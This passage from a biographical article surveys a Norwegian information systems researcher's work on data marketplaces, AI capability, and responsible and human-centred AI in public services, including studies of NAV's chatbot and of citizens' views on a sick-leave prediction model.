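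A case study followed in 2021. A literature review in the *Journal of Business Research* and two papers on hackathons, short events where teams develop ideas, appeared in 2022. Opland and Pappas then worked with Katja Bley on what motivates employees to innovate, and Opland's 2024 thesis was about interventions in public organisations. Unlike the surveys of managers, interventions let researchers watch an idea succeed or fail. But the researchers help produce the result they are judging, and an organisation that invites them in is probably keener on innovation than most.

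### The metaverse and markets for data

The European projects AGORA and FAME, both scheduled to end in 2026, extend the interest in data ecosystems to particular technologies. AGORA studies the metaverse, a loose term for shared virtual worlds in which people might work, shop and meet. According to the University of Agder, AGORA's doctoral training combines ethics and information science, computing, and business, and involves both companies and universities. Pappas and Ariana Polyviou had already written about the metaverse's potential value to business in 2022.

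FAME deals with a practical obstacle noted in the 2017 review: what a firm can learn depends on the data it can get. Some firms buy data or exchange it with partners. FAME's marketplace is for data used in embedded finance, meaning financial services inside other products, such as a loan offered at an online checkout. The marketplace is federated, so it links separate data providers instead of gathering everything in one company's cloud, and it extends the technology of an earlier European project, i3-Market. In 2023, Pappas and colleagues in Agder also published two papers on a marketplace for health data.

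### From data capability to AI capability

Researchers soon applied the reasoning about analytics to artificial intelligence. Mikalef and Manjul Gupta published a study of "artificial intelligence capability" and firm performance in 2021. Pappas published another with Samuel Fosso Wamba, Maciel Queiroz and Yulia Sullivan in *Information Systems Frontiers* in 2024. Its title in NTNU's list indicates that they examined AI capability and firm performance from the perspective of sustainable development, with data-driven culture as the mediator.

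In the 2017 review, a data-driven culture was part of an analytics capability, so a firm without it could not have the full capability. Here, culture is a mediator, separate from the AI capability, and the capability affects performance through it. A firm could then be good at AI and still gain little because its managers keep deciding by instinct. The causation could also run the other way, since firms that already trust data are more likely to invest in AI.

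## Responsible and human-centred AI

Much of Pappas's work on AI since 2021 concerns public services. Someone in Norway who needs sickness benefit has to deal with NAV, the welfare administration, and can't go elsewhere like a shopper who dislikes a store's recommendations. His main collaborator in this work is Polyxeni Vassilakopoulou, a professor in the University of Agder's information systems department.

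Responsible AI is the development and use of AI according to principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability. It is often hard to establish who is responsible for a mistake. Vassilakopoulou and three colleagues, not including Pappas, pointed out in *Responsible AI* (2022) that different people build a model, work with its data, decide when to use it and oversee its performance. If a caseworker wrongly refuses a claim after a bad prediction, any of these people might be at fault.

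Human-centred AI, the subject of Pappas's 2025 review with Vassilakopoulou and Stefan Schmager, is designed around the needs, understanding and control of the people who use it or are affected by it. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, described the aim as AI that augments and empowers people instead of harming or replacing them. Human-centred AI overlaps with responsible AI, but a benefits system could be fair and well documented and still give claimants no way to talk to a person.

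### The Agder group and AI4Users

The University of Agder's page for its Human-Centred AI group lists Vassilakopoulou as leader and Pappas as a professor. The Inforte biography, which is probably older, names Pappas as leader. His University of Agder profile of January 2024 mentions only that he works in the group. Vassilakopoulou may have taken over from him before 2024, but none of these pages records a change, and the biography may be wrong.

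University of Agder's *Research Team* lists Vassilakopoulou as lead of AI4Users, the group's project on AI in public services, and Pappas as a member, alongside researchers from NTNU and the University of Oslo. The project addresses the "black box" problem, which is that people often cannot tell how an AI system reaches its results. Most research on this problem is for data scientists, but AI4Users is for citizens, caseworkers, middle managers and policymakers, who need different things from an explanation. A caseworker has to know when to disregard a prediction, while a citizen may want to know which personal data the agency used.

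The researchers planned to build and test prototypes, turn what they learned into design principles, and train people through partnerships with public bodies. The work continued after the funding period ended in 2024. The University of Agder's *IS Research and AI* (2025) describes a December 2025 conference where the team presented its results to staff from NAV and the health sector.

### NAV's chatbot and its service agents

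NAV's grant to Agder funded Frida@work, a project on chatbot conversations that ended before they were complete. *Developing human/AI interactions for chat-based customer services* (Vassilakopoulou, Haug and colleagues, 2023), a related study, examined what a chatbot offers to the service agents who answer the public's questions. The article appeared online in July 2022, and Pappas was the last of its four authors.

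Vassilakopoulou and colleagues used clinical inquiry, in which researchers help an organisation with a practical problem and learn from doing so. Researchers and practitioners looked together for affordances, the possibilities for action that Pappas also studied in Nepal. The users in this study were the agents, not the citizens typing questions. The researchers were interested in hybrid teams, in which the chatbot and the agents provide a service together, although an agency might judge a chatbot by how many enquiries it keeps away from staff.

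For example, a chatbot can tell a parent when a benefit will arrive, but a parent who has just lost a job and whose partner works abroad needs a human agent who can ask follow-up questions. If the agent can see what the parent has already told the chatbot, the parent doesn't have to start again. A good division of work therefore depends on the handover as well as on sorting easy questions from hard ones. Vassilakopoulou and Pappas wrote a separate conference paper on handovers in 2022, and two master's students at Agder wrote a thesis on improving them at NAV.

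The project encouraged agents to discover uses for the chatbot through their own work, which is sensible because they see where conversations fail and what citizens ask next. But a project that trains agents to notice new uses will probably find more of them than an ordinary workplace would. The journal also accepted the article five months before the release of ChatGPT. Newer chatbots can handle many questions that once needed a person, so any particular division of work from that period is probably out of date, though the advice to work out that division with the staff remains more useful.

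### What citizens thought of a sick-leave prediction

*Exploring citizens’ stances on AI in public services* (Schmager, Grøder and colleagues, 2024), whose five authors include Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, draws on interviews with 20 people in Norway in 2022. They were asked about an AI model that predicts how long someone's sick leave will last, so that caseworkers can concentrate on the people who most need follow-up and others might be spared unnecessary meetings. The article does not name the agency developing the model, but it is almost certainly NAV, where two Agder students studied caseworkers for a thesis the following year.

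The model needs personal data that the agency already holds for other purposes. Under European law, an agency may have to ask for consent before it reuses such data to train AI. Schmager and colleagues therefore built a prototype of a web page that explained the system and asked for consent. It included:

- a chart of the process, showing where a caseworker was involved
- a table of the data used and the reasons for using them
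- a chart of how much each factor influenced the prediction

Schmager and colleagues chose participants aged 18 to 65 to resemble Norwegians on sick leave in age, gender and education. The participants rated their knowledge of AI at 2.2 out of 5 on average. They first rated their trust in the government and their comfort with AI in public services, then used the prototype while thinking aloud, and finally gave further ratings and answered open questions.

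All but one participant consented to the use of the AI tool. Before seeing it, ten were comfortable with AI in public services, eight were neutral and two were sceptical. In a 2023 conference paper, the same five authors attributed a generally favourable attitude to trust in government, humans in the loop and perceived transparency. A human in the loop is a person who takes part in an otherwise automated process, here the caseworker who makes the decision.

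In the 2024 article, Schmager and colleagues rearranged these reasons using social contract theory, the tradition in political philosophy that bases a government's authority on an agreement with the people it governs. They preferred it to stakeholder theory, which they considered too managerial to describe what governments and citizens owe each other. They also added another reason, the balance between individual and collective benefit.

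| Level | Relationship | Reason for a favourable attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Macro | Government and citizens | High trust in government |
| Meso | Individual and society | Benefits for both the person and the public |
| Micro | Citizen and agency during the request for consent | Humans in the loop; transparency about data and process |

Participants relied heavily on trust. One said, "I don't have time to read all this, but I trust the government." Another trusted a telecoms company less because such companies sell data. Some called themselves naive about the state.

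One participant recalled that, while having radiotherapy, they were called to meetings about returning to work, and thought a tool that prevented this would save public money. Others wanted to keep the right to ask for a meeting, or worried that sorting people into groups would hide the details of their cases.

Most participants wanted a person involved in decisions. They thought a caseworker could use discretion, and that they could explain a mistake to a person but not to a machine. One asked, "Where should I complain to?" Two participants preferred to remove people from the process. One of them thought pushy claimants got more from caseworkers, so a system that could not hear anyone shouting or crying would be fairer.

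Several participants found the explanatory text too legalistic or statistical, and some could not follow the process chart. The data table surprised people who had not known how much information the government held, and some wondered whether their employers could see it. Schmager and colleagues still concluded that the availability of explanations helped to reassure people who did not fully understand them, but asked whether such trust is enough for fully informed agreement. The finding is awkward for a project about making AI understandable, because a misleading explanation might also reassure people without informing them.

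They also argued that transparency builds trust, because participants became more comfortable after using the prototype. The evidence is weak. By their count, about 40% of the participants (eight people) raised their rating, 40% kept it and 20% (four people) lowered it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. They describe only seven individual increases. The question also changed from AI in public services generally to "such a tool", so some people may have found a modest aid for caseworkers less worrying than whatever they had imagined.

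The interviews are better evidence of how people reason than of how many would agree. Consenting in a prototype had no real consequences, and a moderator was watching. The participants also gave their views in 2022, when few people had used a system like ChatGPT.

### Countries with less trust

Schmager and colleagues acknowledged that trust in government is particularly high in Norway and called for studies elsewhere. They suggested that greater transparency could help build trust where it is lacking. Human involvement and clear information could be useful in any country, but their effect may depend on how much people trust the government. A caseworker reassures people who expect a fair hearing, but those who have known officials to be hostile or corrupt may prefer a machine.

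Research elsewhere gives reason for caution. Global Government Forum's *License to build* describes qualitative research in which people's views of AI reflected their experience of inequality and distrust of those in power. Participants also worried about the companies that supply technology to public bodies. The Norwegian participants who trusted the state more than private firms might have answered differently if the page had named a commercial supplier. In *The (next) savior has arrived?*, Fischer and Döring (2024) surveyed 1,577 people in Germany and 413 in Austria and found that they had only modest expectations of new technology in both public and private services.

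Schmager and colleagues also described public systems that had serious problems. An Austrian system that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work raised concerns about discrimination. Dutch courts found that a system for detecting welfare fraud violated citizens' rights, and an Australian system for recovering overpaid benefits caused distress to citizens and staff. Distrust can be reasonable in such cases, and a clearer web page would not remove the reason for it.

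The sample leaves a similar question open within Norway, because matching people on sick leave by age, gender and education does not ensure that a study includes immigrants or people who have lost a dispute with the agency. Schmager and colleagues noted the criticism that social contract theories pay too little attention to what these contracts leave out.

Schmager developed the research further in his 2025 doctorate, which was part of AI4Users. Wehus (2025) reported in *Artificial intelligence should help people, not replace them* that it had produced 12 principles to prevent public bodies from abusing Norwegians' trust. A University of Agder article on the thesis adds that other countries can adapt the principles despite different levels of trust. That is plausible for advice such as defining the problem before choosing AI, but it would need to be tested in those countries.

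### Putting principles into practice

Many organisations have published principles for AI, but publishing them is much easier than following them. Pouria Akbarighatar has led several studies of this problem with Pappas and Vassilakopoulou. According to the University of Agder's *Pouria Akbarighatar*, he was a data analyst at Iran's largest mobile operator before he came to Agder as a doctoral fellow. He is now an assistant professor in the group.

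Akbarighatar, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI Principles*, studied how practitioners rate such principles. Practitioners gave higher ratings to the principles they thought their organisations supported and applied more. The researchers suggested that organisations may struggle with the lower-rated principles because expertise varies, resources are limited, and it is hard to turn a written principle into an algorithm. Practitioners may also rate some principles higher because their employers already apply them. The study measured practitioners' perceptions, so it does not show whether the systems treat anyone more fairly.

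The same four researchers published *Enacting Responsible AI* in *Information Systems Frontiers* in 2025. NTNU lists its subtitle as "A Configurational Analysis of AI Principles in Practice". Pappas had already used configurational analysis to study shoppers and students, and this paper applies it to combinations of principles. The approach suits the subject because the principles depend on each other. For example, a bank might explain every loan decision clearly and still discriminate, or use a fair model but give rejected applicants no way to correct an error in their records.

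The approach also differs from a maturity model, which ranks organisations by level. Xu describes one for human-centred AI with five levels, from "Initial" to "Optimizing". A model like this gives managers a clear plan but assumes that all organisations should develop in much the same way. A configurational analysis allows for several routes. A small public agency might rely on close human review, while a large company might rely more on automated testing and formal audits. Pappas, Katja Bley and Susanne Strahringer had already used fsQCA in 2024 to build a maturity model with multiple pathways.

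This is a reason for organisations not to copy another organisation's programme without checking whether their circumstances are similar. It doesn't justify choosing the cheapest combination and ignoring the rest. If privacy makes no difference in a configuration, that means only that the chosen outcome occurred with or without it, and people still have a right to privacy. The results also depend on which outcome researchers choose, since practices that satisfy managers may not protect the public.

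Training is one response to uneven expertise. In 2022 Charlotte Husom Grøder, Schmager, Pappas and three colleagues designed a course to teach information systems students about responsible AI through experience. Their follow-up study of the effects of such teaching appeared in the *Scandinavian Journal of Information Systems* in 2026. In related teaching at NTNU, master's students from different subjects have worked together on AI in welfare. The University of Agder's *Design for Responsible AI and welfare* describes a 2024 course in which they discussed and evaluated their proposals with AI4Users researchers.

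### Human values and alignment

In 2025 Pappas and Vassilakopoulou published "Human Value Alignment in AI", a chapter in the *Handbook of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Wei Xu. Value alignment means making an AI system behave in accordance with human values. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues reviewed 172 papers and found that researchers often used the term imprecisely.

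Xu's introduction to the handbook includes human values among the foundations of human-centred AI, alongside hybrid intelligence and sociotechnical systems. A sociotechnical system consists of people, organisations and technology that affect one another. From this point of view, an agency can improve alignment by changing the model, but also by changing who checks the results, how citizens appeal, or whether it uses AI at all. Xu argues that existing frameworks often lack developed ways to turn values such as fairness and accountability into design practice. Akbarighatar and colleagues found much the same problem in organisations.

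Xu also describes a dispute over whether AI should be a tool or a teammate. Critics of the teammate idea fear that it weakens human control. Xu accepts collaboration with AI as long as people keep the leading role and the final authority. This matches what most participants in the sick-leave study wanted, but not what the two who expected fairer treatment without people wanted. Both groups valued fairness but disagreed about how to achieve it. Designers who want to align a benefits system with "citizens' values" therefore have to decide how to settle such disagreements and who takes part in the decision.

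Vassilakopoulou also wrote a 2025 conference paper with A. Kotsialos, "AI Alignment as Infrastructuring", which is listed in the University of Agder's *Selected Publications*. Information systems researchers use "infrastructuring" to mean the continuing work of building, repairing and adapting systems that many people share. The term implies that an agency cannot finish aligning an AI system before launch, because laws, staff and public expectations keep changing.

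Pappas's university biographies include no views on AI regulation or catastrophic risk. AI4Users held an event on the European Union's AI Act in March 2025, but he is not listed among the speakers in the University of Agder's account. He also co-wrote, with many others, a 2023 article on what ChatGPT meant for research, practice and policy, but with so many contributors it is poor evidence of his own views on regulation.
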